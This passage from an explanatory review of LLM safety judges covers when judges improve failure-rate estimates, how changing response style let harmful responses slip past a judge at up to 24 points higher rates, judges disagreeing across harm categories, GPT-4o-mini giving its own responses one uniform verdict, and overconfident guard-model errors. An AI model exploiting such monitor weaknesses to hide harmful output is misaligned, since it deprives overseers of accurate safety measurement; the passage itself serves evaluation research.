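Judges are therefore most useful where harm is common. By Feng and colleagues' formula, adding this judge improves on human labels alone only when about 8% or more of responses are harmful, assuming the limit is close to the true rate. They tested the method on Safe RLHF data with Alpaca-7B, which often gives harmful answers, and it beat human labels alone when the judge was accurate. They caution that their approximations may be less precise for rare failures, and that safety labels people disagree on need a different treatment. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few expert labels with many judge labels to estimate the failure rate.

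A judge's error rates on one kind of response may not hold for another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful responses a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Policy training changes style, so a developer should measure a judge's errors on responses from the trained policy.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports how six language models judged GPT-4o-mini's responses in six languages. The judges were more consistent on violence and other overt harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, rated most responses in those fields unsafe. GPT-4o-mini gave all of its own responses the same safety verdict. HC-RLHF and RAD both relied on GPT-4o-mini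 as their outside judge, though they had it compare two answers, which is a different task from rating one. The result is still a reason to use more than one judge and to check them against people.

A judge's confidence is also an unreliable guide to which responses people should check. Lek and colleagues counted how often guard models were wrong while more than 90% confident. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models they tested, had a high rate of these errors. A developer would miss these errors by having people check only the responses the model was unsure about.

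Errors in the human labels also affect a judge's measured accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that scoring a judge against imperfect labels measures its agreement with the annotators, which can differ from its accuracy. A developer who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the judge and the annotators err independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle harm, the judge will appear to catch more harm than it does.
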